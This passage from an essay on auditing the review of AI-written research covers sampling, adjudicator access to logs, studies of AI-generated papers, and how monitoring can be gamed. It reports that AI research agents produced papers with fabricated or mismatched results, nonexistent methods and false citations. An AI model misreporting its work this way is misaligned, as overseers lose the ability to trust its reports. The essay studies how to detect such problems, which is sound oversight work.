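The organiser should mix some rejected items into the pile, for instance ten among thirty, because the adjudicator could guess the first verdict if every item had been approved. Rejected items also help when authors make few mistakes. In that case even Anna's approvals will contain few faults, so counting bad approvals can't show whether a reviewer's verdicts depended on the work. But if the items a reviewer rejected turn out to be no worse than those the same reviewer approved, the verdicts probably didn't depend on it.

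### What access the adjudicator needs

The adjudicator needs the code, the raw data and the logs of every run, including runs that the report leaves out. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that a reviewer who sees only the text would not notice even if the author had invented every ablation (an experiment that removes one component).

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested how much access to logs and code helps an AI auditor built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The auditor checked AI-written studies for one fault at a time, such as training on the test data or reporting only the best of several results, and half the studies had the fault. It was right 51.4% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the paper, and 74.0% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. Even with both, it wrongly flagged 30% of the studies without the fault. At these rates,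 if 10 of 100 approved studies had the fault, the auditor would flag about 8 of them along with 27 sound ones. Newer models may do better, but this auditor had an easier task than a real adjudicator because its instructions named the fault to look for.

A reviewer who has the code may still be unable to run it. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI reviewing system that tries to run authors' code and repairs broken settings. The system completed at least one experiment for 14 of 28 papers with code, but only 8 papers yielded a result that tested one of their claims. Missing resources affected 11 papers. An organisation that plans to audit its approvals should therefore save the data, model weights and software environment when it approves the work.

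The adjudicator also has to trace each important number to the run that the report describes, not just find it somewhere in the files. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run. An adjudicator who only searched the agents' files for each value would have accepted almost all of them.

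### Sampling high-stakes conclusions more heavily

Suppose an organisation approved 300 conclusions last year, of which 40 supported decisions to release a model and 260 were routine. A simple random sample of 40 would include only about five of the high-stakes ones. The organiser could instead draw 20 from each group.

If the adjudicator finds four bad approvals among the high-stakes items and one among the routine ones, the total is five in 40, or 12.5%. This overstates the rate for the whole year, because the sample contains too many high-stakes items. Weighting each group by its real size corrects this:

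overall rate = (40 × 20% + 260 × 5%) / 300 = 7%

The organiser learns more about the conclusions that matter most, but less about the others. If one approval in a sample of 20 turns out to be bad, the true rate of bad approvals could plausibly be from about 1% to 24%.

Someone other than the first reviewer should draw the sample, and only after that reviewer has submitted their verdicts. Otherwise, the reviewer could take extra care over the items that will be reviewed again.

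### Honest disagreement

Competent people disagree about research, so a different verdict does not by itself make the first one bad. The adjudicator should ask whether the work has a fault that should have stopped a competent reviewer, rather than whether they would have approved it themselves, and should name any such fault.

Allowing more than two answers also helps. Yue and colleagues sort claims into supported, flawed, questioned and unverified. A claim is flawed if no reasonable explanation from the authors could justify it, and questioned if their reply might settle the doubt. An organiser could count the flawed conclusions as bad approvals straight away, but ask the author and the first reviewer about the questioned ones before a second adjudicator decides.

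The unverified group may be large. In Yue and colleagues' study, ten master's and doctoral students with reviewing experience left 53.6% of the claims they assessed unverified. *Beyond fabrication* warns against treating such claims as false, since most of the claims its automatic checker could not certify did have a source. The organiser should report unverified claims separately.

Two people can review the same items independently to find out how much the count depends on the adjudicator. If each rejects five of 50 conclusions, and three of those rejections are the same, the rate of bad approvals is 6% when both must object and 14% when one objection is enough. The results should include both figures.

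### How many items, and how many hours

| Items reviewed | Bad approvals found | Plausible true rate | Hours at 2.2 per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0–10% | 66 |
| 50 | 5 | 4–21% | 110 |
| 60 | 0 | 0–5% | 132 |
| 300 | 0 | 0–1% | 660 |

If 10% of approvals were bad, a random sample of 30 would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of containing none. A clean sample of 30 therefore makes a rate above 10% unlikely, but a rate of 5% is still plausible. When the adjudicator finds no bad approvals, 3 divided by the number of items sampled is a good approximation of the upper limit on the rate of bad approvals.

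These limits assume that the adjudicator finds every fault. An adjudicator who catches only 70% of faulty conclusions could find none in 30 even if the true rate were about 14%. The organiser can estimate the share of faults the adjudicator catches by adding a few reports with planted errors to the pile.

The 2.2 hours per item is the average time Bai and colleagues' experts needed for an interpretability study, but a deeper review can take days. Reviewing 30 items at 16 hours each would take 480 hours.

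AI assistance might reduce this. In Yue and colleagues' study, reviewers working alone found 5.6 known issues per paper in 95.6 minutes, while those who received a report from the AI system found 9.4 in 24.8 minutes. However, the list of known issues started from claims that the system's own software had extracted, which may have favoured it. AI help may be most useful for checking code. Several scientists in Kim and colleagues' study praised AI reviewers for this, and one wrote that it was the only way they had beaten that paper's human reviewers. Adjudicators should still write down their own findings before reading the AI system's report, or they may check only what the report covers.

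### Two AI-written papers, graded by people who had studied the question

The best-qualified adjudicator may be someone who has spent months on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public and gave it to an AI agent. They then asked the original authors to grade the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing time for each question.

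The authors rejected both papers. The first was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. David Africa of the AI Security Institute gave it 2 out of 6. He thought the five main traits looked hand-picked, and the results did not extend to a larger set of ten. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, which Africa thought might be circular. The paper also more or less conceded that changing the weights worked no better than an existing method.

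The second question asked for a detector that uses the internal workings of a tabular-data model to warn when the model has become less accurate on new data. The agent tried several internal signals without success and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this conclusion "a huge leap" and gave the paper 1 out of 6. The agent also proposed a detector that did not use the model's internals, but Nguyen considered it largely a repeat of earlier work. Both authors found the papers hard to read.

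Most of these objections concern what the agent concluded, not whether it did the work. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the final papers misrepresented experiments, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every result. So a reviewer like Boris might have approved both papers.

Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's collaborators estimated the chance that the original authors would rate an agent's paper a weak accept or better. The median was 30%, and answers ranged from 10% or less to 95%. If each paper independently had a 30% chance, both would fail about half the time, so the two rejections are only weak evidence against the forecast. The median was 60% for a lower standard, such as a novel and defensible answer that fell short of an acceptable paper. The original authors did find a few minor results interesting.

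AI reviewers had already raised many of the original authors' objections. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, but it mostly returned "weak reject" and listed the most damaging faults among many small ones. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. The authors' main contribution was recognising which faults were fatal.

The graders were not neutral, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa commented that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave this out of a real review. The criticism of the second paper seems less likely to reflect bias, because the agent's AI reviewer also objected that six failed statistics do not prove that nothing would work. There were only two papers and both were rejected, so the study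 doesn't show whether these graders would have recognised a good one. It does show what a well-informed adjudicator can notice, but it gives no rate of bad approvals because no reviewer had approved the papers beforehand.

### What reviewers found in the files of the FARS papers

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger exercise. FARS is an automated research system from the company Analemma that wrote 166 papers on AI in 417 hours, for about $1,120 each. Fifty-five volunteers wrote 282 usable reviews of 140 of the papers. The average rating was 3.17 on a scale of 0 to 10, where 6 meant acceptable, and no reviewer gave more than 6.

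Reviewers also had to audit each paper against its code, logs and raw output. They formally recorded an integrity violation in 47 reviews, which covered 39 papers, or 28% of those reviewed. Tang and colleagues then used a language model to sort the problems that reviewers described in their comments. The most informative groups were these:

| Problem | Reviews that described it | Of those, reviews that recorded a violation |
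|---|---|---|
| Biased or confounded experiments | 64 | 22 |
| Contradictory numbers or statements | 37 | 19 |
| Methods or baselines that don't exist or don't match the code | 22 | 20 |
| Results that contradict the logs or have no source | 21 | 16 |
| False or misused citations | 16 | 13 |

The audit added most in the third and fourth rows. A reader of the finished paper cannot see that the code ran a different model from the one described, or that a figure in a table appears in no log, but contradictory numbers and false citations are detectable without the files.

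Tang and colleagues say that the audit exposes problems that ordinary peer review cannot. This is plausible, but the same people rated the papers and audited the files, and no separate group reviewed the text alone. The study therefore can't show how many of the problems ordinary reviewers would have missed.

They also say that reviewers reliably caught the gravest failures, but nobody can know that without a full list of those failures. The reviews of one of the system's better papers give reason to doubt it. Three reviewers rated the paper 6, 6 and 4 and praised its clear hypothesis, but only one reported a problem with its files. For at least 31 of the 39 papers with a recorded violation, only one reviewer recorded it. Some of these papers had no other reviewer, but about two thirds of the reviewed papers had two or three, so in many cases a second reviewer probably had the same files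 and recorded no violation. A single adjudicator with full access may therefore miss a lot.

The audit found very few violations in the papers that reviewers liked. Reviewers recorded violations in 43.5% of the reviews with a rating of 0, but in only one of the 50 with a rating of 6. The better papers may simply have been more honest, or reviewers may have lowered their ratings after finding a violation. Reviewers may also have searched the files less carefully when they liked the paper, as the medical reviewers did with positive results in the trial by Emerson and colleagues. An organisation that audits approvals should worry about this last explanation, because approved work is work that somebody liked. It might help to ask adjudicators to finish the file audit before they judge the paper's merits.

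### The adjudicator has no answer key

A thorough adjudicator can still be wrong, because nobody knows the right answers to the sampled questions and the adjudicator may share the first reviewer's assumptions. Suppose 10 of 50 approved conclusions are false. Five rest on misread data, and the other five rely on a measure that the whole field wrongly trusts. A careful adjudicator who also trusts that measure finds only the first five and reports an error rate of 10%, when the true rate is 20%.

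The count therefore measures how far the first review fell short of careful review as currently practised, not how often approved conclusions are false. This is mostly an advantage when judging a reviewer, since someone who missed what every expert would have missed was not rubber-stamping. It is a serious limitation for anyone deciding whether to rely on the conclusions.

The count also depends on what the adjudicator treats as a fault. Reviewers recorded a violation in 28% of FARS papers, far below the 84% in the study by Lee and colleagues. Different systems wrote the papers, but the FARS rules were also more lenient, since reviewers were told not to count garbled author names or tiny numerical differences as violations.

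One partial remedy is to choose an adjudicator from another school of thought. A researcher who doubts that sparse autoencoders find meaningful features would probably ask about random networks first, but might also reject everything that uses the method. The organiser can guard against this by having the adjudicator state beforehand what evidence would be convincing, and by including a solved case in which the method gave the right answer. Kirgis and colleagues took a milder approach. They disclosed that some of the core team doubt that AI is about to improve itself uncontrollably, brought in collaborators with other expectations, and reported where the group disagreed about why the agents had failed.

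Replicating a few items depends less on anyone's opinion. *The Denario project* (2025) describes how the team behind an AI research system checked one of the system's astrophysics papers by writing their own code to reproduce its figures and claims. For feature 4217, a colleague could write new prompts and repeat the switching-off experiment. If lying no longer fell, the original result would be in doubt, whatever the adjudicator had thought of it. But a few successful replications are weak evidence about the remaining approvals. Even if 63% of them would fail to replicate, three chosen at random would all succeed about 5% of the time. A successful replication also does not settle the interpretation, because lying could fall every time for a reason unrelated to intent.

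The organisation can also reopen old approvals when methods improve. Before Heap and colleagues compared trained and random networks in 2025, a careful adjudicator might well have accepted a high explanation score without that comparison. Later discoveries like this are easily lost. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) gives an example in which one researcher checks a paper's proof, another runs its code, and a later team finds that its result holds only under narrower conditions. Their findings stay scattered across private notes, code repositories, referee reports and social media.

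To avoid this, the organisation can record the methods and assumptions behind each conclusion at the time of approval. If a measure later proves unreliable, someone can list every approval that relied on it. Reviewing 40 such approvals would take 88 hours at 2.2 hours each. Any faults found are a reason to withdraw the conclusions, but not to blame the first reviewers, who had no reason to look for them.

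## Reaching a verdict from several signals

A team that runs several of these tests will get results that seem to conflict. A reviewer might spend an hour on each report, write specific comments and still approve every altered version. Listing what each test would show under different conditions helps make sense of such results.

Nominal review comes in two forms that need different remedies. Some reviewers make no effort, while others see the fault and approve anyway because they lack the time to pursue it or the authority to stop the work. Suppose Clara had found garbled text in the refusal experiment, told her manager, and approved the report because the model's release was due the next morning. She would have approved the report whatever she found, so her review would have been nominal even though she checked the experiment and reported the fault.

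### What each test would show

| Test | Real review | Inadequate: tries but can't find the fault | Nominal: makes no effort | Nominal: sees the fault but approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Relevant files and enough time | Often long and busy | Short, with few files | Relevant files and enough time |
| Written review | Specific, with a condition for refusal | Specific, but about side issues | Generic | Names the fault, or leaves it in private notes |
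| Planted errors | Finds many and refuses | Finds blatant ones, misses subtle ones | Misses most of both | Finds many and approves |
| Altered evidence | Approves less often | Approves about as often | Approves as often | Approves as often, but may comment differently |
| Interview | Explains the weakest step | Explains the procedure, misses the weak step | Repeats the summary | Explains the weakest step and why it didn't matter |
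| Agreement with a careful colleague | Above chance | Near chance for hard faults | At chance | At chance on verdicts, above chance on faults |
| In-depth second review | Few bad approvals | Bad approvals with faults the reviewer never noted | Bad approvals of every kind | Bad approvals with faults the reviewer had noted |
| What to do | Keep sampling | Training, better tools or a specialist | Fewer reports, a reason to care, or another reviewer | More time and the power to refuse |

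No single test reliably distinguishes a reviewer who tried but did inadequate work from one who made no effort. Both miss the subtle planted errors, and neither changes their verdict when the evidence is altered. A long log suggests effort but is easy to fake, and someone who skims may notice a blatant fault in the summary. Two results together are much more convincing. A reviewer who ran the code and caught the blatant faults, but missed the subtle ones, was probably trying.

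It is equally hard to tell real review from the kind Clara gave under pressure. When the work is sound, both leave the same log, comments and verdict. A reviewer who names a fault and then approves the work may have given in to pressure or thought the fault minor. To find out which, someone has to compare the reviewer's verdicts on altered reports with their comments, then ask them privately what they would have decided if the choice had been theirs.

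Reviewers whose managers keep overruling them may also stop writing objections down. Their reviews then look like those of someone who never read the work, and a manager who demands more effort will make things worse.

### Combining the results in odds

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that a reviewer's approvals are nominal, or odds of 1 to 4. The manager then multiplies the odds by each test result's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that result is among nominal reviewers than among other reviewers. All the numbers here are illustrative.

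| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of nominal review | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Altered evidence did not move the verdicts | 6 | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| Peer-prediction score near zero | 3 | 18 to 4 | 82% |
| Very short reviews | 2 | 36 to 4 | 90% |

The last row assumes that the signals are independent within each group of reviewers. Short reviews may be twice as common among nominal reviewers in general, but the difference may be smaller among reviewers who, like this one, did badly on the two other tests. Careful reviewers may do badly on those tests because they are overworked, and overworked people write short reviews too. If short reviews are equally common among careful and nominal reviewers who did badly on both tests, the ratio for a short review is 1 and the probability stays at 82%.

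Passed tests count too, because a manager who multiplies only the ratios from failed tests will make almost any reviewer look nominal. A ratio of 6 could mean that 90% of nominal reviewers keep their verdicts when the evidence is altered, compared with 15% of real reviewers. If this reviewer's verdicts had changed, the ratio would have been 10/85, or about 0.12, and the probability that the review was nominal would have fallen from 20% to 3%.

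The calculation also treats all review that is not nominal as one group. Suppose the other 80% consists of 60% real review and 20% inadequate review. Inadequate reviewers do as badly as nominal ones on the first two tests, but write reviews of normal length. The starting odds of nominal, inadequate and real review are 1 : 1 : 3, and the evidence changes them to 36 : 18 : 3. The probability of nominal review is then 63% instead of 90%, with 32% for inadequate review and 5% for real review. The manager can be fairly sure that something is wrong with the review, but much less sure whether it is nominal or inadequate. Without the evidence from review length, those two would be equally likely.

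How certain the manager needs to be depends on the action they are considering. At a 60% probability that the review is nominal, it makes sense to recheck the reviewer's recent high-stakes approvals and talk to them privately. Even a 90% probability doesn't justify dismissing a reviewer on the calculation alone, because one in ten such reviewers would be wrongly accused.

### Where the ratios could come from

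Psychologists who test memory and attention have a similar problem, because some patients do not try. They use several checks of effort and multiply the likelihood ratios. The meta-analysis *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* treats a 57% probability of invalid performance as too low to decide a case, and recommends several independent checks along with other information about the patient.

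One way to measure a ratio is to ask people to behave in a known way. In *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, 90 of 156 participants were told to fake a brain injury. On one part of a memory test, 42% of them scored below 12, compared with 14% of the others, a ratio of about 3. An organisation could likewise ask some colleagues to judge a batch of reports from the summaries alone and others to review the same batch carefully. With an AI reviewer, it could withhold the files in half of several hundred runs. But people asked to be careless may behave differently from habitually careless reviewers.

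The organisation should also check separately for each group whether the signals overlap. *Optimising classification of Parkinson's disease* did this for patients and healthy people, and found correlations between −0.03 and 0.07 among the ratios from different tests, low enough to multiply the ratios together. But an independent signal can still add little. When a sleep questionnaire was added to a smell test, the false-alarm rate fell from 3.6% to 3.0% with the tests catching 80% of patients, and rose from 6.4% to 6.7% with them catching 90%.

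Analyzing everyone together can make separate checks look redundant. In *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample*, people who failed one check of effort were usually more likely to fail another. The checks may duplicate each other, but the same pattern would appear if they were otherwise independent and some people weren't trying.

Nobody seems to have measured these ratios for reviewers of AI-produced research. The medical-journal experiments give detection rates, but we don't know how much effort those reviewers made. The probability in the example would be 57% if the three ratios were 3, 1.5 and 1.2, and 97% if they were 10, 5 and 3. The calculation is therefore more useful for making a manager's assumptions explicit than for producing a precise figure.

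Some reviewers will remain hard to classify as real or nominal. *Multivariate Models of Performance Validity* (Erdodi, 2022) combined the number and severity of failed effort checks into an index for 452 adults. The index caught 65% of those whom established tests had identified as not trying, and cleared 97% of the rest. A fail therefore multiplies the odds that someone was not trying by about 22, but a pass only reduces those odds to about a third of their previous value. Erdodi also found that "indeterminate" was a legitimate third outcome. Organisations should allow it for reviewers too, and collect more evidence before deciding.

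### A plan for 200 explanations a week

Suppose a team approves 200 AI-written explanations of network components every week. Before choosing any tests, its manager should work out whether real review is possible. Bai and colleagues' experts needed 2.2 hours per study. At that rate, 200 reviews would take 440 hours, which is a 40-hour week for eleven people. If the team has only 100 hours, each report gets 30 minutes. That could be enough if an AI system has already rerun the code and made the comparisons with random networks, so that the human reviewer only has to examine the results and the interpretation. If nobody has made those comparisons beforehand, the manager can conclude without any test that most approvals lack them.

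The plan below assumes that an AI system has done that work and that a first review takes 30 minutes.

| Check | Reports a week | Assumed time | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs for everything, and a closer look at unusual reviews | 200, of which 20 need a closer look | 6 minutes for each closer look | 2 |
| Blind duplicate review | 20 | 30 minutes | 10 |
| Altered evidence | 4 | 2 hours to prepare and withdraw, 30 minutes to review | 10 |
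| Interviews | 2 | 30 minutes for two people | 2 |
| In-depth second review | 5 | 2.2 hours | 11 |
| Total | | | 35 |

This adds 35 hours to the 100 that the team already spends, which is roughly the work of one extra employee. The least certain estimate is probably the two hours for preparing altered evidence, since a convincing version may require a new experiment.

The manager should check the logs first because this takes little effort and can show where to look next, for instance at a reviewer who approves long reports in three minutes. But about half of the duplicates, altered reports and in-depth reviews should be based on reports picked at random. Otherwise, reviewers who had learned to keep a respectable log would escape the more informative tests. The other half can focus on unusual reviews and high-stakes conclusions, and the manager should analyse the two halves separately.

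After 13 weeks, the team would have 260 duplicates, 52 altered reports and 65 in-depth reviews. If reviewers approved 90% of the intact versions and 50% of the altered ones, the 40-point gap would have a margin of error of about 16 points, which is small enough to judge the team as a whole. But with ten reviewers, each would have seen only about five altered reports, too few to judge anyone individually.

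### What reviewers do once they know the measures

Reviewers will find out what the organisation counts, and some will supply it. Time is the easiest thing to supply. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for polyps, growths that can become cancerous, while they withdraw the instrument, and guidelines recommend a minimum withdrawal time. *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (Sawhney, Cury and colleagues, 2008) describes a hospital that asked all 42 of its endoscopists to take at least seven minutes. Over 23,910 examinations, compliance rose from 65% to almost 100%, but the doctors found no more polyps per examination than before.

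Some reviewers may have let the extra minutes pass without reviewing any further. Or most may already have been thorough, with little left to find. Either way, a manager who looked only at the review times would have reported a great improvement.

Journal reviewers have also spent more time without producing better reviews. van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers*, randomly told some BMJ reviewers that their signed reports might appear on the journal's website. These reviewers took an average of 182 minutes, compared with 157 for the others, but editors rated the two groups' reviews almost identically (3.40 and 3.36 out of 5). The ratings did not count how many faults each reviewer found, so they could have missed an improvement. All the reviewers had also agreed to take part knowing that publication was possible, and 55% of those invited declined,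 so the more careless ones may have excluded themselves. But Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, studied 18,525 reviews at five journals and found that publishing reports did not significantly reduce willingness to review.

Generic thoroughness is common among auditors who expect an inspection. In *PCAOB Inspections*, Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter (2019) surveyed 55 auditors and interviewed 20 about inspections by the US audit regulator. The auditors described excessive documentation and box-ticking that left less room for critical thinking. A research reviewer under similar pressure might write a paragraph on each of the five standard questions about feature 4217 without asking whether "intent" is the right word.

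Reviewers can also have a language model write such paragraphs. Of the 506 ICML reviewers whom the organisers caught using a model after agreeing not to, 51 had done so in more than half of their reviews. Agarwal and colleagues do not judge the quality of these reviews. ICLR more usefully targets false claims and invented references. It uses detectors to choose which reviews people should examine, and it can reject the papers of reviewers who post such errors. An organisation can do the same by spot-checking the facts in a review, whether a person or a model wrote it.

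### Whether monitoring improves review

The best evidence that monitoring can work comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Highly polluting plants there must hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of audits under the usual system falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many plants paid less for an audit than proper measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors never took some of the readings. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

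Duflo and colleagues changed the audit system for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, they also linked pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

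A smaller study in medicine had a similar result. In *Monitoring colonoscopy withdrawal time significantly improves the adenoma detection rate*, Vavricka, Sulz and colleagues (2016) had nurses secretly time seven experienced doctors. After the doctors learned about the timing and that it would continue, their median inspection time when there was nothing to remove rose from 4.5 to 7.3 minutes, and the share of patients in whom they found adenomas, a type of polyp, rose from 21.4% to 36.0%. The study was not randomised, and the doctors examined 43% fewer study patients in the second period than in the equally long first one, so the results may have improved simply because the doctors were less busy.

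This result is compatible with the failure of the seven-minute rule. Before the Swiss doctors knew they were being timed, only 15% of their examinations without a removal lasted six minutes or more, so they had much more room to improve. NEJM Journal Watch, commenting on the Swiss study, says that longer inspections presumably also need better technique. Monitoring may therefore help most where reviewers have the skill but don't use it, and do little for those who are already trying.

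The argument that monitoring displaces judgement is strongest when the measure is a poor proxy for the review's purpose. In Gujarat, engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, usually within a couple of weeks, so the easiest way for auditors to score well was to report the truth. No instrument can check the meaning of feature 4217 in this way. A reviewer whose pay depends on finding planted errors will look for errors that are easy to plant, and one whose pay depends on agreeing with an adjudicator will learn the adjudicator's opinions. The auditors whom Westermann and colleagues questioned thought that inspections had both improved audits and encouraged box-ticking, and both could happen in research.

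Gujarat also shows how to make a measure harder to game. Everyone knew that engineers would repeat one reading in five, but not which ones. A research organisation can announce that it repeats some reviews and alters some reports, while keeping the items secret and varying the kinds of alteration. It should leave review times out of pay decisions. Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes as a package, so nobody knows how much the surprise visits would have achieved if the plants had still chosen and paid their auditors. An organisation that tests its reviewers but lets authors pick them may get much less than an 80% improvement.

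### What an outsider could ask to see

An external auditor of an AI laboratory depends on the laboratory for access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list the information that companies could provide, from approval emails and system logs to interviews and walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows a piece of work through the whole process. To judge how the laboratory reviews research conclusions, an auditor could ask for:

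- a complete list of the conclusions submitted in the past year with their first-round verdicts, so that the auditor can draw a random sample;
- the hours available for review and the number of reports approved in them;
- the review, log, code and data for each sampled conclusion, so that the auditor can repeat some of the checks;
- the messages and decision records for cases where a reviewer objected and the work went ahead;
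- the results of all planted-error and altered-evidence tests, including abandoned ones;
- private interviews with reviewers, without their managers;
- draft and final versions of earlier findings about the review process, with the reasons for any changes.

The last request matters because reviewers may report fewer faults even when the work has not improved. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they inspected at the four largest US firms in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have become more lenient after political pressure on the regulator. The commentary favors the second explanation but describes it as speculation. It recommends that the firms' clients ask which findings disappeared between the draft and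 final inspection reports, and why.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, and should protect those measures from gaming. An auditor could therefore ask to put a few altered reports into the laboratory's queue, and tell one senior employee about them so that nobody relies on them.

The auditor will have limited time. PCAOB inspectors spend about a week on each audit, according to Aobdia, who studies these inspections. At 2.2 hours each, one person could review about 18 research conclusions in a 40-hour week. Even if all 18 approvals were sound, as many as 15% of the laboratory's approvals could still be bad. An auditor with only a week may learn more from the objections that managers overruled, because even a few could show that reviewers have no power to refuse.

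A dishonest laboratory could also fabricate its records. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception. They consider the top two levels infeasible at present. For now, an auditor can find convincing evidence of nominal review, but a favourable verdict depends partly on trusting the laboratory. The verdict should lapse when conditions change, for example if the laboratory doubles each reviewer's workload or replaces its AI reviewer.

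The auditor's incentives need checking too. A laboratory that chooses and pays its auditor has the same arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and call for urgent work on other ways to pay them.
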